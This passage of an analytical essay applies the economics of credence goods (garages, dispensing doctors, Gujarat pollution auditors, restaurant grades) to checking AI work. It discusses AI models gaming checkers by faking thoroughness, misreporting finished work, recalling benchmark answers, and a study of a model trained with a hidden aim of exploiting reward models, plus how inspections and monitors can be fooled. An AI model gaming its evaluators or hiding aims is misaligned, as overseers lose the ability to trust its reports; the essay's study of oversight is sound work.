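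Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence available to a novice, because she can sometimes confirm for herself that an expert's past claims were right. This is also the kind of evidence that carries over best when the experts are models. A human expert may have made a few dozen checkable predictions in a career, while a tester can put thousands of questions with known answers to two models in an afternoon. She can also ask each model the same question many times in fresh conversations to see how stable its answers are. But the record covers only questions that somebody could eventually settle, and it applies to only one version of the model. It may also make a model look better than it is if the model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested.

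## Separating diagnosis from treatment

A driver who takes her car to two garages still gets both opinions from people who sell repairs. She could instead pay for a diagnosis from an inspector who does no repairs, then take his report to a garage. Darby and Karni discussed this kind of separation in the paper that introduced credence goods. An adviser who earns the same fee whatever he recommends, and nothing from the treatment, has no financial reason to recommend too much of it.

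The garage can then no longer exaggerate the problem. It can still skip work that the inspector ordered, so the driver may want the inspector to check the car again after the repair.

### What separation costs

The numbers from the worked example show what has to go right. Half of all problems are minor, the two treatments cost 2 and 6, and a working car is worth 10. An unnecessary expensive repair wastes 4. A cheap repair of a major problem loses 6, because the car is still broken and the garage has saved only 4. Suppose that bringing in an inspector lowers the share of minor problems that garages overtreat by *x*, raises the share of major problems that they undertreat by *y*, and costs *e* for the extra examination. The average gain per driver is

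2*x* − 3*y* − *e*.

If overtreatment falls by 40 percentage points and the inspection costs 0.5, the net gain is 0.3. If undertreatment also rises by 10 points, the net gain is zero.

The extra examination costs more in some trades than in others. A pharmacist can fill a prescription without examining the patient, but finding the fault in a gearbox is much of the repair. The standard model's commitment assumption fits cases like the gearbox. Economists call the savings from doing two jobs together economies of scope. Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe separating doctors from pharmacies as a remedy for overtreatment, and the savings lost in that case are probably small. They are large in car repair and surgery, where separation may just replace the waste of overtreatment with the waste of a second examination.

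Separating diagnosis from treatment can increase undertreatment, because an adviser on a flat fee gains nothing by looking carefully and may never hear what the mechanic found after opening the engine. Greiner and colleagues tested separation in a laboratory market framed as medicine, with one participant diagnosing and another treating. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that prices fell and overtreatment fell by 26 per cent, but undertreatment rose by 19 per cent. Efficiency rose by 5 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

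Separation can make it easier to pay for a careful diagnosis. In a model by Bester and Dahm, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also describe, nobody else sees how much effort the adviser puts into the diagnosis, and only the buyer sees whether a cheap treatment worked. If she paid the adviser less after a failure and kept the difference, she would gain by reporting a success as a failure. With a separate adviser and supplier, she can pay the same total either way. For example, she might pay the adviser 3 and the supplier 5 if the cheap treatment works, and 1 and 7 if it fails. Her report then affects only how the money is split, so she has no reason to lie, and the adviser has a reason to be careful. The supplier earns more after a failure, which does no harm in the model but might tempt a real supplier to do the job badly.

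All of this assumes that nobody pays the adviser for recommending a particular treatment. If a garage earns 2 more from an expensive repair than from a cheap one, it can offer the inspector any amount below 2 for each unnecessary recommendation and still profit. If it earned the same from both repairs, there would be no extra profit to share. Such payments are common in finance, where the firms that create products pay commissions to the people who recommend them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study by Anagol and colleagues in which undercover customers asked Indian insurance agents for advice, and the agents recommended a suitable product in as few as 5 per cent of cases. Telling customers about commissions may not help much. Work by Loewenstein and colleagues suggests that disclosure can make advice more biased and customers less likely to reject it.

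### Doctors who sell the drugs they prescribe

Prescribing is a good test of the mechanism because in much of Asia doctors have traditionally sold drugs to their own patients. In Japan, the government sets each drug's retail price, and the doctor keeps the markup over the wholesale price. Iizuka (2007), in *Experts' agency problems*, studied prescriptions for high blood pressure there and found that the markup influenced which drugs doctors chose, but that doctors responded more strongly to what their patients paid than to their own profit.

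An earlier draft, *Experts' Agency Problems* (Iizuka, 2001), uses the average margin on each of more than 40 brands over several years to estimate how much weight doctors gave to margin alongside price and quality. The estimates imply that a doctor would make a non-elderly patient pay up to 79 cents more to gain a dollar himself. The doctor therefore valued a dollar of the patient's money about 1.27 times as much as a dollar of his own, which agrees with the published conclusion.

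Iizuka then recalculated the prescriptions with the margin set to zero. Demand for the drugs fell by as much as 14 per cent and spending by as much as 21 per cent. The simulation held prices constant, but a real reform would probably change them too. In a second simulation, elderly patients, who paid a fixed amount per visit, had to pay for drugs on the same terms as everyone else. Demand fell by 13 per cent, almost as much as when the doctors lost their margin. This effect is surprisingly large for a credence good, because these patients knew no more about blood pressure than before. Doctors seem to have been more careful with patients' money when the patients had to pay for the drugs.

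*Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka, 2012) found that doctors often failed to consider patients' costs when choosing between a brand-name drug and its cheaper generic, and that they responded to the difference in markup between the two.

### Taiwan's reform and its exemption

From 1997, Taiwan tried to remove doctors' margin on drugs by barring doctors in clinics from dispensing them. It introduced the ban one region at a time and exempted clinics that employed a pharmacist on site. *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership* (Chen, Gertler and Yang, 2013) uses the staggered introduction and national insurance claims to estimate that owning a pharmacy raised doctors' prescriptions by 7.6 per cent.

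The reform significantly reduced drug spending at clinics without a pharmacy, but it lowered the total cost of care much less. Doctors who lost drug income ordered more diagnostic services, which they could still sell. Close to 40 per cent of the clinics that had no on-site pharmacy before the reform added one to escape it.

Whether that was worth doing depended on size. A clinic gains from hiring a pharmacist if

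*N* > *F* / *g*,

where *N* is its number of patients, *F* is the yearly cost of the pharmacy, and *g* is the extra profit per patient from being able to sell drugs. If the pharmacy costs 30,000 a year and brings in 3 per patient, every clinic with more than 10,000 patients will hire one. The exemption therefore let out the clinics that treated the most people.

An exemption like this makes sense if patients benefit from having the doctor and the pharmacist in one place. Chen and colleagues looked for such benefits and found none. Patients with diabetes or high blood pressure did not take their medicine more reliably, and preventable medical mishaps were no less common. The United States has a similar exemption in the Stark Law of 1989. The law bars doctors from referring patients on public insurance to facilities in which they have a financial interest, unless the service is part of their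 own practice. Over the following two decades, 27 per cent of physician groups expanded the scanning they did in their own offices.

Some clinics that sent prescriptions out sent them to a pharmacy nearby. Chen, Chou and Hwang (2006), in *Application of Concentration Ratios to Analyze the Phenomenon of "Next-Door" Pharmacy*, concluded that patients of Taiwan's clinics could fill most prescriptions at only one pharmacy. This pattern doesn't prove a financial tie, since the nearest pharmacy is also the most convenient. However, Iizuka reports that in Japan the pharmacy in front of a clinic often had a financial tie to the doctor, through ownership or rebates, and that the practice seems to have continued for a while after it became illegal in 1996.

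South Korea's 2000 ban on doctors dispensing drugs was stricter, and it mostly reduced unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions. Antibiotics do nothing for a viral illness, so prescribing them for one is overtreatment. According to *Prohibiting physicians from dispensing drugs reduces overall drug use and inappropriate prescribing*, the share of patients with viral illnesses who received antibiotics fell from 80.8 to 72.8 per cent. For bacterial illnesses, where the drugs can help, it fell only from 91.6 to 89.7 per cent. But doctors who no longer sold antibiotics still prescribed them to nearly three-quarters of patients with viral illnesses, so profit can't have been the main reason. Habit and patients' expectations are more likely reasons, and separating prescribing from dispensing doesn't address either.

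The Korean ban was also expensive. Doctors went on strike, and *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* notes that the government raised their fees by as much as 44 per cent to settle it.

### When the surgeon makes the diagnosis

Heart disease is a harder case than drugs because a cardiologist who performs procedures may also be better at judging who needs one. *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care* (Afendulis and Kessler, 2007) compared elderly Americans whose coronary artery disease was diagnosed by an "integrated" cardiologist, who could also provide surgical treatment, with those diagnosed by a cardiologist who could not.

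On balance, diagnosis by an integrated cardiologist led to higher spending and similar health, but this average combines two opposing effects. Integrated cardiologists matched patients to surgical treatments better, which saved money and improved health. But they spent more on patients who received the same kind of treatment, and their patients did worse because the nonsurgical care was poorer. The better matching came from knowledge shared between diagnosis and treatment, which separation would lose. A hospital that banned integrated diagnosis would probably save money, but some patients would get the wrong procedure as a result.

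### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The inspector, the prescribing doctor and the cardiologist all decide what somebody needs. An auditor decides whether somebody did what they were supposed to, but he has the same conflict of interest if he depends on the firm he audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to have their pollution audited and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

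Under the old system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, regardless of a plant's actual emissions. For particulates (soot and dust), they reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

In a two-year experiment, researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors also earned more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

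Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect, because the plants received them all together. The repeat measurements look especially important. An auditor with a flat fee and no fear of losing clients can still easily save effort by inventing readings, and a second team with its own instruments can catch him.

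### Dividing the work between AI systems

A developer can separate the same roles in an AI system. Before work starts, one model can decide what a task needs, for instance that fixing a bug requires changing one function or that a summary requires reading all forty documents. A second model then does the work, and a third checks whether the second did it.

The third job is often the easiest to do well. An ordinary program can record every command an agent runs and every file it opens, so the agent's claims that the tests passed or that it opened forty documents can be checked against the record without relying on anyone's opinion. The record is like the old part a mechanic hands back after a repair, except that the customer knows which car it came from. It doesn't show whether the model understood what it opened.

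Deciding what a task needs is harder, and separating that decision from the work again means repeated work. To judge whether a 400-line patch could have been 40 lines, the checker has to understand the shop's code almost as well as the model that wrote the patch, which may mean rereading all of it. The developer can avoid this by giving the checker the first model's notes, but a checker that starts from those notes is more likely to accept the first model's view of the problem.

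Side payments between models can arise without a secret agreement. If the worker's reward depends on passing the checker, training will favour whatever the checker approves, including arguments written to persuade it. Separating the two roles can therefore fail even if the checker gains nothing.

### One model in two roles

The easiest way to separate the roles is to give the same model two sets of instructions, one for the worker and one for the checker. This removes some faults, because the checker starts without the worker's earlier mistakes in its context and is told to look for problems. But both roles have the same gaps in knowledge and the same biases. A model that favors long answers will write them as the worker and approve them as the checker.

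A model's bias towards its own outputs is hard to measure because a strong model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) allowed for this by using expert human ratings as a measure of quality, with nine models as judges and more than 5,000 pairs of prompts and answers. Some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both now old, still scored their own outputs higher than the quality justified. They also favoured other models from the same family.

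*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, and much of the time this was justified because their answers were more often correct. But when their own answer was wrong, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer it anyway. Letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this problem.

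These results suggest that self-preference is more a failure to detect one's own errors than a uniform bias toward one's own work. This is worse for developers because the bias is largest on the answers that most need a separate judge, whereas a constant bonus would be easy to measure and subtract.

Using a different company's model as the checker avoids direct self-preference, but the two models may still make correlated errors, and they may have learned from the same kind of reward. In the earlier illustration, raters gave a bonus of 0.15 to work that looked thorough. Suppose one developer trains a worker on those ratings, and another trains a checker to predict them. The worker learns to make its work look thorough, and the checker learns to add 0.15 for that appearance. The checker then approves what the worker has learned to fake, even though the two models have never communicated. This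 resembles the clinic with a pharmacist on its payroll, where two people do separate jobs but the same source of income influences both.

A checker becomes more independent if its reward comes from another source. A developer could plant known faults in some of the outputs, reward the checker for finding them, and penalise it for objecting to sound work. Without the penalty, the checker would learn to report faults everywhere, like a doctor who is paid for each disease they diagnose. The planted faults serve much the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, they train the checker only on faults the developer thought of, and the checker may learn to recognise planted faults by their style.

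### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

AI developers do much of the grading of their own systems. For example, the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresents finished work less often than its predecessor came from OpenAI's own simulation and an automatic judge. OpenAI published some unflattering results alongside it, so there is no reason to think it invented the figure. But a developer that grades its own model decides which tests to run, when to stop looking and what to publish, and honest people can make all of those decisions in the company's favour without misreporting any numbers.

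Outside evaluators help less if they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But an evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason not to annoy the company that controls it, so the developer still has an influence over its evaluator that plants lost in the Gujarat experiment.

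In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Embedding addresses the main drawback of separation, the loss of shared knowledge. An evaluator inside the company may be able to see training records and internal tests, and can ask the engineers what a strange result means, so she doesn't have to work out from the finished model what its developers already know.

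Embedding also brings the evaluator closer to the people she is judging. Taiwan's on-site pharmacists worked inside the clinic too, and prescribing there did not improve, because the doctor still kept the profit. An embedded evaluator could be in a better position, but this depends on whether somebody other than the developer chooses her, pays her and can renew her contract, and whether she may publish a bad result without permission. Both commitments are voluntary, so a company could in principle end the arrangement when the findings are inconvenient and would be most useful.

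A legal duty to be audited is harder to drop, and Illinois will impose one on AI developers from 2028. But the duty alone doesn't make audits honest, since the plants in Gujarat had the same kind of duty throughout. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, competing audit firms will know that a reputation for strictness loses business. A regulator could instead copy the Gujarat system by collecting developers' fees into a common fund, assigning auditors at random and sending a second team to repeat part of the work.

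Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from, and few organisations can currently evaluate an advanced AI model. Some of those organisations employ people who used to work for the developers or hope to. The repeat check is even harder to copy. The second team in Gujarat could put an instrument in the same chimney and get a reading that did not depend on anyone's judgement. If two teams disagree about whether a model would report its own mistakes when nobody is checking, a regulator may have no comparable reading to settle the disagreement.

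## Tests that make a hidden quality checkable

A buyer can sometimes get her own measurement, as the team in Gujarat did when it repeated the auditors' measurements. A patient can't feel her cholesterol level, so she can't tell unaided whether a drug has lowered it. She can find out from a blood test a month later, which turns a credence attribute into an experience attribute. A tenant who tests her tap water for lead before drinking it turns a credence attribute into a search attribute.

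A label can do the same for a buyer who has no instrument. Caswell and Mojduszka (1996), in *Using Informational Labeling to Influence the Market for Quality in Food Products*, argue that labels can turn experience and credence attributes of food into search attributes. A shopper can't taste precisely how much salt or saturated fat a ready meal contains, but she can compare the figures on two packets before she buys. However, she is inspecting only the label, so she still relies on whoever measured the contents.

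### Grades in restaurant windows

For most diners, the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen is a credence attribute. On most nights a dirty kitchen makes nobody ill, and a diner who does fall ill may blame the wrong meal.

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera film of filthy restaurant kitchens. The county had inspected restaurants for years without showing diners the results. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant a card for its window showing its grade: an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and just the numerical score for anything lower. Some cities made restaurants display the card at once, and others let owners choose for some months.

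Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that compulsory display of grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3 per cent, and optional display by 3.25 points. The raw average rose from about 75 to 90, but two changes in the scoring rules account for roughly ten points of that. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant) and by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by 1 per cent at those with a C.

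Higher scores could mean that kitchens were cleaner or that inspectors were more lenient. An inspector who knows that a score of 89 will cost the owner thousands of dollars may overlook a dripping tap. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors don't control, and found that the cards cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 per cent.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after the paper appeared, and officials or commentators cited it in 61 per cent of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. But when Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records from five years to 26, the result did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years before the cards were introduced,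 and admissions were already falling from that peak. The original method also detected almost the same "effect" in other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title. They still find a pronounced decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the decline is insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. This is possible, but a salmonella outbreak that hit the whole region would also explain the pattern, even if the cards had no effect.

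Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so those findings still stand. Diners evidently responded to the cards. It is much less certain that they got cleaner food, because the hospital figures were the main evidence that did not come from inspectors.

Under the scoring rules, a restaurant could also improve its grade without becoming much safer. It lost 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 5 for badly washed utensils and 2 for a dirty toilet. A restaurant with all three faults scored 88 and got a B. Cleaning the toilet raised the score to 90 and the grade to an A, even though the food was still at the wrong temperature.

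### Trust in the certifier

A buyer who relies on a certificate trusts the certifier instead of the seller, which is often better for the buyer. A diner in Los Angeles in 1998 could choose among more than 20,000 restaurants, and she could more easily learn whether one county department did its job than how each kitchen operated.

A certificate is more informative when bad sellers rarely get one. If half of all kitchens are clean, and inspectors give an A to every clean kitchen and a tenth of the dirty ones, a kitchen with an A is clean 91 per cent of the time. If they give an A to nine-tenths of the dirty ones, the figure falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent chance that a kitchen picked at random is clean.

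*Fudging the Nudge* (2012), an earlier article by Ho, found such problems in practice. Nearly all restaurants in San Diego got an A. In New York, inspections were inconsistent, and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean a restaurant would be later. Inspectors there also had to settle disputes over grades, which drew them away from more serious hazards.

A diner who reads only the card can't discover any of this, so the quality of the certificate is also a credence attribute. In their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) ask whether certifiers necessarily report accurate and unbiased information. The answer depends partly on who pays the certifier, as it did for the auditors in Gujarat, and partly on whether anyone can repeat the certifier's measurement. Tests of AI work differ a good deal in whether others can repeat them.

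### Four tests of AI work

The table sets out four ways of checking an AI system or its output.

| Test | Input | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software tests** | A program and a list of checks | A computer runs the program and compares the results with the expected ones | Pass or fail | The checks differ from what the user needs |
| **Machine-checked proof** | A statement and its proof in a formal language | A program verifies that every step follows | Accepted or rejected | The formal statement is not the intended one |
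| **Factored evaluation** | A hard question and two rival answers | Judges ask easier subquestions until they can check the answers | A preferred answer | A judge errs, or the subquestions miss something |
| **Inspection of internals** | The trained model | Auditors look for internal activity associated with a hidden aim | A suspected aim, or none | Auditors miss the aim or misread the activity |

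Anyone with the same files can repeat the first two procedures and get the same result, except for the occasional software test that depends on how the computer is set up. The other two depend more on human judgement.

### Software tests that reject good programs

METR found that software tests pass many patches that a project's maintainers would reject. The tests can also fail patches that work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the benchmark METR used, which OpenAI had helped create.

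For each problem, a model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch. A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else.

OpenAI had already tried to remove bad problems in 2024, when it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over the previous six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were at fault. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

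At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, the tests for one problem imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a patch that had repaired three, so models fixed the fault described and failed on the other two. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

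OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a model had struggled with them, so the 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of those 82 would score about 84 per cent.

Models can sometimes pass a flawed test by remembering the answer. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had another model question three systems from different companies about the benchmark. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. The projects are public,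 so their code easily ends up in training data.

OpenAI no longer reports scores on the benchmark. It competes with other companies on such scores, so it has an interest in which tests the industry uses, but the audit also counts against its own models. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the independent research organisation Epoch AI, also labels the benchmark "Flawed". These flaws were a credence attribute of the test for a customer who saw only the score. Experts needed several rounds of review to find them.

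### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof checker has a more exact standard than a software test. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. In Lean, an author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a missing argument, but anyone can search the file for that word. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, and Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean files contained no such gaps.

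A larger release followed on 6 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An internal model had produced them, using on average about as much computation per result as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company released Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

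Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments or clarify conditions. About 42 per cent of the main results had a formal version. A proof checker will reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, which a tired referee may accept. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which discussed an earlier set of research-level proofs, had acknowledged in February that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

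The number of attempts explains why an exact check matters so much here. Suppose a model tries 4,000 problems, solves 300 and produces a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest. If expert referees catch 98 per cent of the wrong proofs, 74 will still get through, and about a fifth of the accepted results will be false. A proof checker that accepts no invalid proofs removes this problem, however many the model submits. (These figures are invented, and nobody yet knows the error rate among the manuscripts that lack a formal proof.)

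The checker confirms only that the formal statement follows from the definitions, so a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes it in Lean but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number, the statement becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would then accept a proof a few lines long in a file titled "Goldbach", though the actual conjecture would remain unproved.

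The checker reduces the expert's work to reading the statement, which is usually far easier than reading the proof. The saving is smaller in fields where a statement rests on many layers of definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by using shared definitions that many others have already worked with.

A formal proof can't show whether a result is new or important. A mathematician can search the literature for an earlier proof, but the importance of a theorem, like that of other research, is a matter of opinion.

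### Questions broken into parts

Most questions have neither a formal proof nor a list of expected results. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the notes for a 2019 talk by the research organisation Ought, begins with someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because of possible complications, and another recommends it because it will pay for itself within ten years. She can't tell which answer is better, and the experts, whether people or AI models, may be optimising only for the score she gives them.

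She can judge some smaller questions, however. If two experts list the factors discussed in the ten most relevant Reddit posts about the surgery, or in the latest clinical trial, she can read the sources and see whose list is accurate. These answers help her judge the harder question of which factors to consider. With that answer and a comparison of surgery and glasses on each factor, she can choose between the original recommendations. Ought calls this factored evaluation. The judge breaks the evaluation of an answer into easier evaluations, and keeps breaking those up until she reaches some that she can do herself. If the experts are AI models, her final choice becomes the reward.

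Ought tested the idea with people, because the language models of 2019 were too weak. In one example, the judge had to decide, without reading the article about it, whether a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice could have worked. Ought's *What we do and why* describes a similar set-up with music reviews. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge, but neither could falsify a quotation. Each of the judge's questions then went to a new judge, who had to choose between the experts' answers in the same way.

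Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Good strategies for asking questions did not emerge through practice, though the team had hoped they would, and judges made avoidable mistakes. In an extreme case, 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without reaching a verdict.

Large trees of questions are a problem because errors accumulate. If each judgement is right 95 per cent of the time, and the verdict depends on all 42 being right, the verdict will be right only about 12 per cent of the time. Ought considered giving each question to several people and taking a vote. With three independent judges per question, the figure rises to about 74 per cent, but this takes three times as many judgements. Ought also tried having the two experts agree to pursue a single branch of the tree and concede the rest. If that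 branch is three questions deep, the verdict is right about 86 per cent of the time without any voting, provided that the experts picked the branch that decides the dispute.

Even perfect judges could miss something that none of the subquestions covers. The woman considering surgery can verify that a list matches ten Reddit posts, but not that people on Reddit mention everything that matters. The music reviews were also easier to judge than her question in one respect, because the judges could rely on the quotations, as they could in some of the debate experiments. These experiments are old, and today's models could ask and answer thousands of subquestions cheaply, but the subquestions would still need to settle the original question together.

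### Looking inside the model

The tests so far examine a model's outputs. An auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only because it has something to gain could try to examine the model itself.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model with a hidden aim so that auditors could practise finding it. They trained the model on invented documents about faults in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate even when it doesn't belong. They then trained it to exploit some of these faults. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, whatever the user wanted.

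Four teams who knew nothing about this aim then investigated the model, and three identified the aim. They questioned the model, searched its training data and looked at its internal activity. To study that activity, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates it into many components. Ideally, each component is active mainly when the model is processing one idea. An auditor can look up which components are active when the model puts chocolate in a stew. If one of them is otherwise active mostly on text about the preferences of reward models, she can investigate whether those preferences explain the chocolate.

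The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies, without access to its internals or training data. There were only four teams, so this could be chance, but it supports giving outside evaluators more access than ordinary customers have.

The experiment is weaker evidence for inspecting internals than it may appear. The successful teams also had other tools, and the training data contained documents that described the faults. If an aim emerged unplanned during training, there would be no such documents, and its components might be much harder to recognise. All four teams also examined a model that had a hidden aim, so the experiment can't show how often auditors would report a hidden aim in a model that has none. Without knowing that, it would be hard to interpret a certificate that a model has no hidden aims.

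Researchers can check the method only on aims that somebody planted, because they know the right answer only for those. The field studies of dentists and garages had the same limitation, but a healthy tooth in an experiment is like any other healthy tooth, whereas nobody knows whether a planted aim is much like a natural one.

### What rewarding the measured attribute does to the rest

A developer who has a good test will want to train on it, but this can make the AI's work worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains how this happens with employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If schools pay teachers according to pupils' scores in basic skills, for example, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

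Suppose a programmer on a fixed salary is content to work eight hours a day, and doesn't mind how she divides them between making code pass its tests and making it readable. Her employer asks for an even split. Suppose also that the value of the code is the product of the hours she spends on each, because code that lacks either quality is useless. She produces

4 × 4 = 16.

The employer then introduces a bonus for passing tests. She now works ten hours, all of them on tests, and produces

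10 × 0 = 0.

She works harder and passes more tests, but the employer is worse off. Even a very small bonus for tests would lead her to divide her time the same way, because readability earns her nothing. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that in such cases it can be best to pay a fixed wage and not reward even the tasks the employer can measure well.

Their result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If tidy code were also the quickest way to pass the tests, the bonus would improve both. Whether such tasks compete for an AI model is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by task. Training on true correctness made Wen and colleagues' models less misleading, whereas training partly on "Love" reactions lowered the helpfulness and safety scores of Meta's chatbot.

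A fixed wage works for the programmer because she is willing to do some good work without a bonus. It is less useful to an AI developer, because a model learns nothing from equal rewards. The developer can still give the test less weight or stop training earlier, and accept a somewhat lower test score. The developer can also look for measures of the neglected attributes, even poor ones, as an employer might ask a colleague to read the programmer's code once a month.

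### Keeping some tests out of training

The usual reply to Holmström and Milgrom is that a developer doesn't have to base rewards on the same tests it uses to judge the result. It can hold some tests back, vary them, or never use them as rewards.

Held-out tests are tests the model was not trained on. If a model has learned a trick that works only on the training tests, it will score lower on held-out tests, and the developer will notice the gap. But tests don't stay held out for long once they are public, as the audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. OpenAI now favours writing new tasks privately and having trained reviewers grade the solutions as a whole, which it admits takes a lot of resources.

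A private test can also become less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between versions of a model. On a benchmark of 500 problems, a model that solves three-quarters of such problems will get a score with a random error of about 2 percentage points. If a developer tests 20 equally good versions and their errors are independent, the best score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. This happens even if no version has trained on the test, because the developer is selecting for luck. The developer may also be selecting for tricks that the test doesn't detect.

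Varying the tests makes preparing for any one of them less useful. A developer who can measure ten attributes might check one at random on each task. A model that neglects an attribute then loses reward a tenth of the time, which has the same average effect as checking all ten every time at a tenth of the weight. This spreads the model's effort across all ten attributes with a tenth as many checks. It doesn't help with attributes that nobody can measure, which the model may still neglect in favor of the ten.

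The strictest policy is to use some tests only for measurement. This matters most for inspections of a model's internals. If a developer rewarded a model whenever auditors found no sign of a hidden aim, training could remove the aim or only its signs, and the auditors could not tell which. If a test never affects the reward, training does not directly favor models that hide things from it.

But a developer that finds a problem will want to fix it and test again. Suppose an inspection misses a hidden aim 20 per cent of the time, and the developer retrains the model after each bad result without ever removing the aim. If the misses are independent, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the first five versions will pass, and the developer would then release it in good faith. To interpret the clean inspection report, a regulator would need to know how many earlier versions had failed,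 much as a reader of the mathematical manuscripts benefits from knowing that the model attempted 4,000 problems.

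## Why the class of a good depends on the evaluator, and how AI progress changes it

A developer's staff learn more from a clean inspection report than a regulator does, because the staff know how many earlier versions failed. Whether the report's reliability is a credence attribute therefore depends on who reads it.

An attribute's class depends on the evaluator, in particular on what she knows, what tools she has, and how much time and money she can spend. If any of these changes, the attribute can change class even though the work stays the same. AI progress is changing all of them, as well as the work that people have to judge.

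### Predictions that anyone can check later

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) describes the same dependence on the evaluator for statements. A statement is esoteric if it belongs to a field of expertise and a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and she may be able to tell. Goldman adds that these are not fixed kinds, because the same statement can be esoteric from one position and exoteric from another.

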